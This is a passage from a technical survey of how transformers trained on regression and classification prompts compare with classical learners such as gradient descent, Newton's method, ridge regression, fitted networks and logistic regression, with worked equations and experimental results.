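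The convergence proof depends on where training starts. Zhang and colleagues initialized most blocks of the attention matrices to zero, including those that are zero in the final solution, and kept the scale small. They left open whether training converges from other random starting points. The starting point of the gradient step matters too. If the true weights in the task distribution had a nonzero mean, it would make sense to start the step from that mean, but a linear layer with a zero in the query's output slot can only start from zero weights. *The initialization determines whether in-context learning is gradient descent* (2025), a workshop paper, states the dependence in its title.

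Both proofs assume that the examples are independent. Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026), in *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, extended the optimality result to noisy time series, in which each value depends on earlier ones. When the layer predicts each value from the one before it, the best linear layer again takes one gradient step. They have no proof for longer windows, but the trained weights resembled a generalised form of preconditioned conjugate gradient, a faster iterative method.

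### Deeper models and the softmax

If each layer took one plain gradient step, a model with five linear layers would perform like five steps of gradient descent. The deeper models of von Oswald and colleagues did better than that. Their behaviour matched a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every step:

$$x_j\leftarrow (I-\gamma XX^\top)\,x_j .$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs as columns. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which makes their variance more even across directions and lets gradient descent converge faster. For example, if $XX^\top$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.25, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 changes them to 0.25 and 0.19, and their ratio falls from 4 to 1.3.

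When von Oswald and colleagues used one layer repeatedly, they could still average its weights with those of the GD++ construction without increasing the loss. With five separate layers, the predictions matched GD++ almost perfectly, but averaging the weights no longer worked. The comparison also required tuning 10 parameters, a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer. For the deeper models, the evidence that training finds GD++ therefore comes mainly from predictions, and the tuning makes it weaker than in the single-layer case.

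Restoring the softmax causes a more basic problem. Softmax weights are always positive, so if all the example outputs are positive too, a single head that uses them as values gives predictions of the same sign for every query. A linear rule's prediction changes sign when the query is negated. In the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax layer with one head could not match one gradient step with any learning rate or starting weights they tried.

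Two softmax heads together can approximate a gradient descent step. For a small inner product $z$, the exponential is roughly $1+z$, so one softmax head computes roughly the gradient step plus an unwanted constant. A second head with the sign of $z$ reversed has the same constant, so subtracting one head from the other removes it. With changes of this kind, von Oswald and colleagues found that softmax models performed well and matched the construction somewhat, though less closely than linear attention did.

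The usual prompt format also takes up a layer, because each input and its output arrive as separate vectors that must be combined before a layer can multiply them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on such prompts, and its loss matched that of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the loss dropped to that level, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the next vector in the prompt and stayed insensitive to the others. They concluded that the first layer copies each output next to its input and the second layer takes the gradient step. Training took about ten times as long as with combined vectors and succeeded only when the first layer had a softmax.

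Placing a feed-forward network before the attention layer lets the construction fit curved functions, because the gradient step then fits a linear model to transformed inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves with 10 examples each. The trained model's predictions closely matched those of a control model that had the gradient step built in. The researchers suggested that language models may learn from prompts in a similar way, but none of these experiments involved a model trained on text.

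### Building algorithms from simple operations

Akyürek and colleagues kept the softmax and the feed-forward layers. They proved that one transformer layer can carry out any of four operations on its internal vectors: moving numbers from one position to another, multiplying two matrices, dividing by a number, and applying a fixed linear transformation. They then wrote two learning algorithms as sequences of these operations.

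Their first construction takes one gradient step on a single example. It moves the input next to its output, computes the current prediction $w^\top x$, subtracts $y$, multiplies the difference by $x$, and uses the result to update $w$. It then moves the new weights to the query's position and multiplies them by the query. The internal vectors must have a length proportional to $d$.

The other construction is for ridge regression, which requires the inverse of $X^\top X+\lambda I$. The *Sherman–Morrison formula* avoids inverting the matrix from scratch, by updating a known inverse $A^{-1}$ when an example $x$ arrives:

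$$(A+xx^\top)^{-1}=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1+x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

The only division is by a single number. Take the small prompt again, with a penalty of 1. The starting inverse is the identity matrix. The input (1, 0) changes its top-left entry to 0.5, and the input (1, 1) then gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&-0.2\\-0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by $X^\top y=(3,1)$ gives the weights (1, 0), the same ridge solution as before. Because the construction stores a whole matrix, its internal vectors must have length proportional to $d^2$.

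These proofs show what a transformer can implement, but the constructions need far too many layers to be what the trained networks do. The gradient step on a single example takes nine operations. At one layer per operation, two examples would need 18 layers and 40 would need 360, but the transformer that matched least squares has only 16. Akyürek and colleagues present the constructions as upper limits on the capacity needed. Researchers have written similar constructions for logistic regression and small neural networks.

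### One architecture, several solutions

In the constructions of Akyürek and colleagues, division relies on *layer normalisation*, a standard component that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* uses the same trick to fit a straight line in just two layers, with linear attention and internal vectors of length 4. For a query $u$, the least-squares prediction is

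$$\hat y=\bar y+\frac{C}{V}(u-\bar x),$$

where $V$ is the variance of the example inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the outputs. The first layer subtracts the averages. The second produces the vector $(V,\,c,\,-c,\,-V)$, in which $c$ is a tiny multiple of $C(u-\bar x)$. The standard deviation of its entries is almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$, so normalisation divides $c$ by $V$ and the network gets its division without any gradient steps.

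Hagiwara, the paper's author, trained this architecture ten times on fresh data. The target was the least-squares prediction, and a penalty pushed unneeded input and output weights towards zero. If a network divides in this way, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second layer should closely follow $1/V$. The correlation was above 0.9 in only two of the ten runs. It was 0.51 in the most accurate run and 0.10 in another of the more accurate ones.

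| Run | Squared test error | Correlation with $1/V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (most accurate) | 0.00063 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.00072 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.00074 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.00105 | 0.93 |
| 5 (least accurate) | 0.00267 | 0.20 |

In run 1, the internal number that dominates the output had a correlation of 0.99 in absolute value with the least-squares prediction. So training can produce the closed-form solution, but it often produces something else that works equally well. This matters for any claim that a kind of transformer uses a single algorithm, since even ten runs of a tiny network on one task did not all learn the same method.

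The construction also assumes a long prompt, because the query is included in the averages. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* removes this assumption by excluding the query from the sums. It also reports an example of a trained model that uses the revised construction, allowing for different but equivalent sets of weights.

### Reading quantities out of a trained transformer

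For full softmax transformers, nobody has matched the trained weights to a construction in this way. Akyürek and colleagues instead probed each layer for $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weights on 4-dimensional problems, with a separate probe for each number of examples. Each probe learned which positions to read from and passed what it read through a small neural network.

The probes recovered both quantities poorly from the input but well from deeper layers, reading $X^\top y$ by about layer 7 and the weights by about layer 12. An algorithm would compute them in this order, but the order doesn't identify the algorithm, because gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all use $X^\top y$. A linear probe did worse than the small-network probe, so the transformer does not store the quantities as plainly as the constructions do.

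A successful probe can mislead because the probe itself may compute the quantity it is meant to detect. The examples completely determine $X^\top y$ and the weights, so if the transformer only gathers the examples in a convenient place, a flexible probe can learn to calculate the rest. Akyürek and colleagues checked for this with a control transformer trained on data in which the true weights were always the same. Probes recovered the quantities much less well from this network. But a network trained on fixed weights can predict without keeping information about the examples, so the control cannot fully distinguish a transformer that computes the weights from one that only arranges the examples so that a probe can compute them.

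The quantity may also be present without affecting the output. Suppose a probe reads the weights (2, −1) for the small prompt, and the transformer predicts −1 at (0, 1). A direct test would change the internal vector so that the probe reads (2, 0) instead. If the transformer uses these weights, its prediction should move to 0. If the prediction stays at −1, the transformer gets its answer without using them. The probing experiments read the vectors without changing them, so they support the claim that a softmax transformer computes something closely related to the weights, but not the claim that it uses them.

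Failing to find a weight vector with a probe would not rule out gradient descent either, because the attention construction of von Oswald and colleagues takes gradient steps without forming one.

### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Fu and colleagues used the pace of improvement from layer to layer to argue that full transformers do something faster than gradient descent. Their main comparison was with *iterative Newton*, which approximates the inverse of $S=X^\top X$ by repeating

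$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_kX^\top y .$$

Let $R_k=I-M_kS$ be the share of the solution still missing after $k$ iterations. Substituting the update gives $R_{k+1}=R_k^2$, so each iteration of Newton's method squares the remaining error, while each step of gradient descent multiplies it by a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.9 in some direction, gradient descent takes 66 steps to bring the error there below 0.1%. Newton's method takes 7 iterations, starting with 90% of the error remaining.

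The two methods are more closely related than this contrast suggests. If Newton's method starts from $M_0=(\eta/n)I$, its weights after $k$ iterations are exactly those of gradient descent after $2^k$ steps. Fu and colleagues started from a multiple of $S$ instead, but the same doubling occurs. A match between one layer's predictions and Newton's method is therefore weak evidence on its own that the layer uses that method, because a suitable number of gradient steps would match about as well. Fu and colleagues found that gradient descent was about as similar to the later layers as Newton's method was.

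Newton's method and gradient descent differ in how the best-matching number of steps grows from layer to layer. Between layers 3 and 9 of a 12-layer softmax transformer, each layer added about three Newton iterations but multiplied the number of gradient descent steps by roughly eight. Layers that each take a fixed number of gradient steps cannot produce this multiplicative growth.

Their test on uneven data is even more convincing. They drew inputs whose variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the rest, and chose new directions for every prompt. A fixed correction stored in the weights therefore could not help, which rules out the solution Zhang and colleagues found for a single linear layer. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still performed like 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as on ordinary data.

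Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers, using internal vectors whose length is proportional to $d$. The proof replaces the softmax with a simpler function and lets every position attend to every other. Its construction performs one iteration per layer, but the trained network appeared to perform three, so the network was not running this construction either. BFGS, another fast method, showed the same steady pace as Newton's method, so they claim only that the transformer approximately implements some second-order method, meaning one that corrects for the curvature of the loss.

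This conflicts less with von Oswald and colleagues' findings than the labels "gradient descent" and "Newton" imply. GD++ also corrects for curvature, and Fu and colleagues note a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can mimic iterative Newton and converge as fast. Both groups found that deep models outpace plain gradient descent. However, the evidence from softmax models is about how fast predictions improve. Fu and colleagues had to train a new output stage for each layer to get its predictions, so they measured what could be read out of a layer, which has the same limits as a probe.

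### The prompt as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer an account that covers softmax attention and needs no assumptions about training. Consider one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output for the query alone and $A(C,x)$ the output when the prompt also contains the examples $C$. Removing the examples and changing $W$ by

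$$\Delta W=\frac{W\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

leaves the output the same, because $\Delta W$ times $A(x)$ is exactly the contribution that the examples would have made. In this sense, the examples act like a small edit to the weights.

The formula holds for every such network, even an untrained one, and still holds if another layer that can take in a context replaces attention, so it is not evidence that a transformer has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues also describe the successive edits from a growing prompt as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this follows from algebra, since any sequence of additive changes can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen loss. That loss need not be the squared error on the examples. They recover the squared error only for linear attention with specially chosen weights, where the edit reduces to the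 single gradient step derived above.

In their experiments, they fine-tuned the feed-forward weights of a transformer trained on linear regression, using ordinary gradient descent on the prompt examples. The test error fell much as it did when the model received those examples in its prompt, and the fine-tuning updates pointed in similar directions to the implicit edits. This suggests that the edits help with the regression task, but it is a similarity between two sets of weight changes, and the model never makes either set while it reads a prompt.

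The edit $\Delta W$ also changes with each query, whereas a classical learner fits one set of weights to the examples and applies it to every query. Dherin and colleagues looked for a single edit that would work for all queries by averaging, in a least-squares sense, over as many as 100 of them. For a one-layer model trained on linear regression, this fixed edit closely approximated the model's predictions on new queries, and the approximation improved as they used more queries to compute it.

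## Transformers trained on two-layer networks, compared with networks fitted to the prompt

Least squares is the best possible predictor for noiseless linear functions, which makes it a natural baseline for the comparisons so far. Curved functions rarely have such a simple optimal predictor, so the result depends more on which baseline a researcher chooses. For functions computed by a random two-layer network, Garg and colleagues used another two-layer network, fitted from scratch to each prompt.

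Garg and colleagues randomly generated a new network with 20 inputs and 100 hidden units for every training prompt. The transformer had the same design as in their linear experiments but received longer prompts, of up to 101 input-output pairs. The comparison network had the same shape as the one that produced the data. They trained it on the prompt examples for 5,000 steps with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. They also tried other learning rates, batch sizes and optimisers, and a network with 400 hidden units, but none did better.

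With 100 examples, the transformer and the fitted network both had an error of 0.17, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Their errors also fell at a similar rate as the prompt grew. The results show only that their average errors match, because Garg and colleagues did not report how far apart the two predictions were on individual queries.

### How curved the functions are

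A random network of this kind is closer to a straight line than it sounds. Since $\max(0,z)=\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z|$, every such function splits into two parts:

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_j a_jw_j\Big)^{\top}x+\tfrac12\sum_j a_j\,|w_j^\top x|.$$

The first part is linear and on average makes up half of the squared size of the output. Much of the second part is a constant, because an absolute value averages well above zero. For the normal inputs used here, the linear part and the constant together make up 82% of the squared size. A linear rule with an intercept could therefore reach an error of 0.18 with unlimited data, and about 0.23 when fitted by least squares to 100 examples.

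The transformer and the fitted network both did better than that, so they must have captured some of the curvature, but they cannot have captured much of it. Most of the curvature is quadratic, and a quadratic function of 20 inputs has 210 coefficients for its squares and products, which is more than 100 examples can determine. The shared error of 0.17 is therefore weak evidence about how the transformer handles curved functions.

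### A shared weakness on linear functions

Garg and colleagues then tested the same transformer on prompts from linear functions, without further training. They also fitted the comparison network to these prompts, using a learning rate ten times higher than before. They had chosen that rate to keep the network's error low, rather than to make the network resemble the transformer.

| Examples | Transformer trained on networks | Network fitted to the prompt | Least squares |
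|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0 |

A two-layer network can represent a linear function exactly with two hidden units, because $z=\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)$, so the fitted network has enough capacity. Its error at 20 examples arises because many functions with bends also pass through the 20 points, and training ends at one of them. The transformer trained on linear functions had an error of only 0.02 with 20 examples, so the error of 0.34 for the transformer trained on networks must come largely from that training.

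The transformer and the network fitted to the prompt fail to a similar degree on a task that least squares solves exactly. This suggests that they share a bias, meaning that they prefer the same sort of function among all those that fit the examples. A shared failure is better evidence of similarity than a shared success, because learners can fail in many different ways but all exact solutions are the same.

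The two learners still match only in average error. At 20 examples, their root-mean-square errors are 0.58 and 0.61 of a typical output. By the limits given earlier, the typical difference between their predictions could be anywhere from 0.03 to 1.19, so they might be making the same mistakes or entirely different ones. At 100 examples, even their errors differ, by a factor of three.

Ridge regression, a much simpler learner, would also show this weakness if its penalty were chosen to suit the random networks. It can only fit straight lines, so it treats curvature as noise. The best penalty is about 7.3, which is the variance of the part of the output that a linear rule with an intercept misses (about 3.6) divided by the variance of each linear weight (0.5). On noiseless linear prompts, a standard approximation from random matrix theory gives this ridge regression errors of about 0.29, 0.04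 and 0.008 at the three prompt lengths. These are about as close to the transformer's errors as the fitted network's are. The weakness shows that the transformer allows for curvature, as it should after training on curved functions, but not that it adjusts the weights of hidden units.

Ridge regression could not have reached 0.17 on the network data, but another method that doesn't fit hidden units might have. A random network's output is a sum of 100 independent terms, so it is roughly Gaussian, and Gaussian process regression with the right fixed kernel probably comes close to the lowest possible error. Adding this method to the comparison would make it a stronger test of the network-fitting hypothesis.

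### Decision trees, where no standard learner matches

Garg and colleagues found no such match on decision trees. Each tree had four levels of yes-or-no tests and 16 leaves. Each test checked whether one randomly chosen input was positive, and each leaf held a random output value. They compared the transformer with greedy tree learning, which repeatedly splits the examples on whichever input best separates high outputs from low ones, and with XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up many small trees. The table gives the errors at 100 examples.

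| Learner | Full inputs | Only the signs of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.12 | not tested |
| Greedy tree learning | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 0.62 | 0.31 |

For the second column, the other two methods were given the fact that only the signs matter, which the transformer could have learned in training. This lowers their error a great deal, but the transformer's error is still less than half of XGBoost's. The transformer could also have learned that the trees have four levels and that the outputs contain no noise. Because there is no noise, two examples with the same output almost certainly reached the same leaf. Neither of the other methods is designed to use this clue, and Garg and colleagues did not test whether the transformer uses it. They suggested that studying how such a transformer works internally might reveal new learning algorithms.

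If the transformer had been compared only with a weak method for learning trees, it would have seemed better than tree-learning methods in general. The same caution applies to the network experiment, where the methods compared happened to include one with an error similar to the transformer's.

### Gradient descent on a network, inside a transformer

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved that a transformer can in principle fit a two-layer network while it processes a prompt, by constructing one that takes approximate gradient steps on the network. In this construction, every position in the prompt carries a complete copy of the network's weights alongside its own example.

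Let the fitted network have hidden weights $v_k$, output weights $u_k$ and a curved function $r$ in each hidden unit, and let $p_i$ be its current prediction for example $i$. With squared error, one gradient step is

$$u_k\leftarrow u_k-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i(p_i-y_i)\,r(v_k^\top x_i),$$

$$v_k\leftarrow v_k-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i(p_i-y_i)\,u_k\,r'(v_k^\top x_i)\,x_i.$$

Each term in these sums depends on a single example and the current weights, so attention can add the terms up across the prompt. Each step takes two layers because the transformer must compute the predictions $p_i$ first. It approximates the products and curved functions with sums of simple piecewise linear functions, spread over attention heads and hidden units. The numbers of heads and hidden units both grow roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in each gradient, so making the gradients ten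 times as accurate requires about a hundred times as many of each.

These requirements rule out the construction as a description of the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained. Its 12 layers would allow six gradient steps, compared with 5,000 for the fitted network. A network with 20 inputs and 100 hidden units has 2,100 weights, but each of the transformer's internal vectors holds only 256 numbers. The theorem also requires a smooth function in the hidden units, which excludes $\max(0,z)$ because it has a sharp corner, and it replaces the softmax in attention with a simpler function.

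In Bai and colleagues' theorem, gradient descent starts with all the fitted network's weights at zero. Every hidden unit then has the same gradient, and exact gradient descent would keep the units identical, so a useful version would have to start from different weights. Small errors can also lead gradient descent on a network to a different solution, so Bai and colleagues give a much weaker guarantee that the transformer stays close to exact gradient descent than they do for least squares or logistic regression.

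### Functions that depend on only a few directions

A transformer that learns part of the network during training needs to fit only the rest to each prompt. Oko, Song and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*, using *single-index* functions $\sigma(\beta^\top x)$, which vary along only one direction $\beta$ of the input. In their tasks, $\beta$ and the polynomial $\sigma$ changed from prompt to prompt, but $\beta$ always lay in the same $r$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space.

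A learner fitted only to the prompt is not given the shared directions, so it has to estimate $d$ unknown numbers and needs at least on the order of $d$ examples. Kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on a fixed set of nonlinear features, needs on the order of $d^P$ examples for a polynomial of degree $P$. Oko and colleagues proved that a transformer can learn the shared directions in training and then needs a number of prompt examples that depends on $r$ and $P$ but not on $d$.

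Their proof covers a simplified transformer, in which a feed-forward layer feeds into linear attention. The first gradient step in training already turns the feed-forward weights towards the shared directions. Combinations of its hidden units can then approximate a set of basis polynomials $h_m$ on those directions, and attention predicts with

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_m\Big(\frac1n\sum_i h_m(x_i)\,y_i\Big)h_m(x).$$

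This is the single gradient step from the linear case, with the features $h_m(x)$ in place of the raw inputs. The prompt determines only the coefficients in brackets, and the hidden layer stays fixed after training. Using fewer variables can greatly reduce the number of polynomial terms. There are 58,905 terms of degree 4 or less in 32 variables but only 495 in 8.

The theorem explains why $d$ does not matter, but not how short the prompts can be, because its error bound contains the factor $r^{4P}/n$, whose numerator is about 280 trillion for $r=8$ and $P=4$. Oko and colleagues also ran experiments with a GPT-2-style transformer. With $r$ fixed at 8, raising $d$ from 16 to 64 made almost no difference to the transformer's errors, whereas with $d$ fixed, it needed more examples when $r$ was larger. It also reached a low error with fewer examples than kernel ridge regression or a two-layer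 network trained with Adam, both of which got much worse when $d$ rose from 16 to 32.

The mismatch is more informative about the mechanism than a match would have been, because a learner that needs fewer examples than any prompt-only method must be using something it learned in training. No network fitted to the prompt alone can describe such a learner. The random networks of Garg and colleagues had weights pointing in all 20 directions, so there was no shared subspace to discover. This may partly explain why their transformer only equalled the fitted network.

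*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* compares two models, each with one layer of linear attention. The *kernel learner* applies fixed nonlinear features before attention. The *feature learner* applies attention to the raw inputs, then applies a nonlinear function learned in training. In these tasks $\beta$ can point in any direction, but $\sigma$ is always the same function and has a linear component. The sum of $y_ix_i$ over the examples therefore points roughly along $\beta$, and on the order of $d$ examples are enough to find this direction. The kernel learner needs on the order of $d^k$ examples to recover the degree-$k$ part of $\sigma$.

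The feature learner's predictions can get worse when the prompt is longer than those used in training, because its final function suits the amount of error in $\beta$ at the training length. A network fitted to the prompt would normally improve with more examples, as the kernel learner does, so this weakness could help identify the feature learner.

In both designs, the nonlinear part is fixed before the prompt arrives. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* cites a 2025 result by Nishikawa and colleagues that transformers with nonlinear layers can also learn features from the prompt, which is closer to what a fitted network does. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) reports that learning features this way further reduces the number of examples needed, and that Mamba, a sequence model that is not a transformer, can also do it.

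*Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) fine-tunes a transformer's feed-forward layer on the examples in each prompt. The number of examples needed again depends on $r$ and not on $d$. This method does fit part of a network to the prompt, but it changes the model's weights, so it is not in-context learning in the sense used here.

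## Transformers trained on classification tasks, compared with logistic regression

Logistic regression is harder to fit than least squares but easier than a two-layer network. It has no closed-form solution for its weights, but its loss has no local minima other than the global one, so gradient descent moves toward the same answer from any starting point.

For labels $y_i$ of 0 or 1, let $p_i=\sigma(w^\top x_i)$ be the predicted probability of class 1, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the *sigmoid*. Without an intercept, the average loss and its gradient are

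$$L(w)=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\log\big(1+e^{w^\top x_i}\big)-y_i\,w^\top x_i\Big],\qquad \nabla L(w)=\frac1n\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

Each example contributes to the logistic loss gradient its input $x_i$ multiplied by its error, which is the predicted probability $p_i$ minus the label. If the label is 1, an example with a predicted probability of 0.9 contributes −0.1 times its input, and one with a predicted probability of 0.2 contributes −0.8 times its input. The least-squares gradient has the same form, with the prediction $w^\top x_i$ in place of $p_i$.

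Setting the least-squares gradient to zero gives linear equations, which a matrix inverse solves. Logistic regression has no such closed formula because $w$ sits inside the sigmoid, so a transformer has to approach the answer step by step. Even Newton's method needs a new matrix at every step, because the curvature of the loss depends on the current probabilities.

With zero weights, every $p_i$ is 0.5, so the first step is a plain sum of inputs, which linear attention can compute without a sigmoid. Later steps need the sigmoid to compute a separate probability for each example. Linear attention only multiplies and adds, so the feed-forward layer must then compute the sigmoid, one position at a time. Other kinds of attention can supply the nonlinearity themselves.

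Bai and colleagues took this approach in a theorem that covers all *generalised linear models*, which pass $w^\top x$ through a smooth, non-decreasing function $g$ to get the expected output. The gradient is the one above with $g$ in place of the sigmoid, and setting $g(t)=t$ gives least squares. The transformer they constructed has no feed-forward layers, and each attention layer takes one approximate gradient step. As in their construction for two-layer networks, the attention heads use $\max(0,z)$ instead of the softmax, and many heads together approximate $g$.

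To predict within $\varepsilon$ of the logistic regression fit, this transformer needs a number of layers proportional to $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss. The number of heads per layer again grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, whereas ridge regression needs at most three because its gradient is linear. A companion result guarantees close to the best possible accuracy with up to about $d^3n$ heads per layer. With $d=20$ inputs and $n=40$ examples, that is 320,000 heads per layer before constants and logarithms, so the construction is not a plausible description of a trained network.

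### An exact step with the softmax

Softmax attention needs no such approximation if the loss changes slightly. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* uses the exponential loss $\frac1n\sum_i e^{-w^\top z_i}$, where $z_i$ is the input $x_i$, with its sign reversed if the example belongs to the negative class. Dividing the gradient by the loss gives

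$$-\sum_i\frac{e^{-w^\top z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-w^\top z_j}}\;z_i .$$

The fractions are softmax weights, so one attention head can take this step exactly. This is a form of *normalised gradient descent*. When a straight boundary can separate the examples, the weights it learns approach the direction of the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the closest examples. Unpenalised logistic regression tends towards the same boundary. The two losses differ in how they treat badly misclassified examples: the weight of such an example grows exponentially here, while in logistic regression its gap $p_i-y_i$ cannot exceed 1 in size.

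The paper also proves that a single softmax layer trained to copy a plain gradient step learns to take a normalised one instead. This is largely because of the architecture, since training from the chosen starting point changes only two numbers, and any positive values for them give a normalised step on rescaled inputs.

### One transformer for regression and classification

Bai and colleagues also trained 12-layer transformers on a mixture of regression and classification. For each prompt they drew a random weight vector of 20 numbers and up to 40 standard normal inputs. The output was $w^\top x$, without noise, in half of the prompts and the sign of $w^\top x$ in the other half. The two kinds of prompt differed only in their outputs. For comparison, they trained other transformers on only regression or only classification.

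A GPT-2-style transformer trained on a mixture of regression and classification tasks nearly matched the average performance of least squares on regression and logistic regression on classification at every prompt length. Transformers trained on only one kind of task did well on that kind and worse on the other. A transformer with the $\max(0,z)$ attention used in the theorem also approached the performance of the better classical method on each kind of task.

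The classification result is evidence against the simplest alternative, which is to average the inputs, with the sign reversed for the negative class, and use the result as weights. This method misclassifies about 23% of queries after 40 examples. A standard approximation for high dimensions puts the lowest possible error at about 17%, and a well-tuned logistic regression falls between the two. However, this range is narrow, and the transformer matches logistic regression only in average performance.

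These prompts also fall outside the theorem, which assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite weights. The labels contain no noise, so a straight boundary always separates the classes and the loss has no such minimum. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) cites a classical result that even random labels are almost always separable when there are fewer than two examples per dimension. The longest prompts here had exactly two, so random labels would have been separable about half the time.

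A transformer that handles both kinds of prompt has to process them differently, and Bai and colleagues constructed two mechanisms for this. One of them, *pre-ICL testing* (ICL is in-context learning), checks the labels before fitting anything. For classes labelled 0 and 1, it uses a function $\psi(y)$ that equals 1 at those two values, falls linearly to 0 within a small distance of each, and is 0 everywhere else. The average of $\psi$ over the examples is 1 only if every label is 0 or 1. An attention layer with six heads computes this average exactly, and the result determines whether the transformer outputs the logistic or the least-squares prediction.

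In *post-ICL validation*, the transformer fits several learners on some of the examples and measures their errors on the rest. It outputs a weighted average of the predictions from the learners whose error is close to the lowest. Given the learners' predictions, measuring the errors and averaging takes three layers.

Validation is useful when the prompt's noise level is unknown. Akyürek and colleagues trained a separate transformer for each noise level, whereas Bai and colleagues trained a single transformer on prompts with noise of standard deviation 0.1 or 0.5. The optimal ridge penalties in their set-up are 0.2 and 5, respectively. The transformer came close to the optimal ridge regression at both noise levels, and with 20 examples it did better overall than ridge regression with any fixed penalty.

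These experiments show that one network can adapt to the prompt, but not that it uses either mechanism. Telling regression from classification is easy, because any output other than 1 or −1 means the task is regression. Inferring the noise level is harder. However, the best predictor for that task is a weighted mixture of ridge regressions, which a network could approximate without setting any examples aside.

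### Two Gaussian classes

Another common design starts from the classes instead of the boundary. Each example belongs to class $s=1$ or $s=-1$ with equal probability, and its input is $x=s\mu+z$, where $\mu$ is a vector that changes from prompt to prompt and $z$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $\Lambda$. The log-odds of the two classes are

$$-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^\top\Lambda^{-1}(x-\mu)+\tfrac12(x+\mu)^\top\Lambda^{-1}(x+\mu)=2\,\mu^\top\Lambda^{-1}x .$$

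The quadratic terms cancel because the classes share a covariance. The best classifier is therefore linear, and its probabilities have the form that logistic regression assumes, with $w=2\Lambda^{-1}\mu$.

Logistic regression estimates this boundary by choosing the weights that make the labels most probable. *Linear discriminant analysis* estimates the class averages and the shared covariance, then puts them into the formula for the boundary between Gaussian classes. A simpler rule ignores the covariance and assigns the query to the class with the nearer average.

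Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, studied a restricted linear attention layer that predicts the sign of

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i s_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} W\,x_{\text{query}} .$$

Training adjusts only the matrix $W$. Up to scale, the part in brackets is one gradient step from zero weights on either the logistic or the squared loss. The layer therefore cannot provide evidence for one loss over the other.

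When $\Lambda$ and $W$ are both the identity, this rule assigns the query to the nearer of the estimated centres, $\hat\mu$ and $-\hat\mu$. If $\mu$ has a fixed length and a random direction, this is the best possible classifier for the task, because the probability distribution of $\mu$'s direction given the examples is symmetric around the direction of $\sum_i s_ix_i$. Training for accuracy on these tasks therefore favours comparing averages, and logistic regression can at best equal that method's accuracy.

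For other covariances, *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2024) finds that a trained single-layer transformer approximates linear discriminant analysis with a known covariance, provided the classes are balanced. As in linear regression, the network stores the correction for the covariance in its weights. Ordinary discriminant analysis has to estimate the covariance from the examples in the prompt, so the transformer does much better on short prompts, but the gap closes as prompts get longer.

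### Fitting wrong labels

Frei and Vardi's main result is a proof that, in high dimensions, the trained layer can reproduce every label in a prompt, including incorrect (flipped) labels, and still classify new queries almost as well as possible. This is called *benign overfitting*, and it can occur even though the training data contained no flipped labels.

For example, suppose $W$ is the identity, a prompt has 20 examples in 1,000 dimensions, $\mu$ has length 6.45, and 4 labels are wrong. If the query is one of the mislabelled examples, its own term in the sum contributes about 1,042, the query's squared length, towards the wrong label. The other 19 examples contribute about 541 towards the correct label. The total therefore favours the wrong label by 501, about three times the standard deviation of the noise. A new query has no term of its own in the sum, and the examples favour its correct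 class by about 499, also about three standard deviations.

Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, tested the same rule over a wide range of settings. The model in these sweeps is the single matrix $W$, not a full transformer. In the setting just described, where each prompt label is flipped with 20% probability, they report that accuracy reached 100% on both the prompt examples and new queries. In other tests, they also flipped query labels at the same rate, which limits the possible accuracy on queries to 80%. In 1,500 dimensions with a $\mu$ of length 8.97, the model reached that limit while reproducing 99% of the prompt labels. With a $\mu$ of length 1.35, it did no better than chance on new queries.

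They also report perfect accuracy on the prompt examples in 100 dimensions with a $\mu$ of length 3, which is hard to explain. In that setting, an example's own term and the opposing pull are about equal, so a comparison of averages would reproduce only about half of the flipped labels. The result would make sense if the evaluation prompts had no flipped labels.

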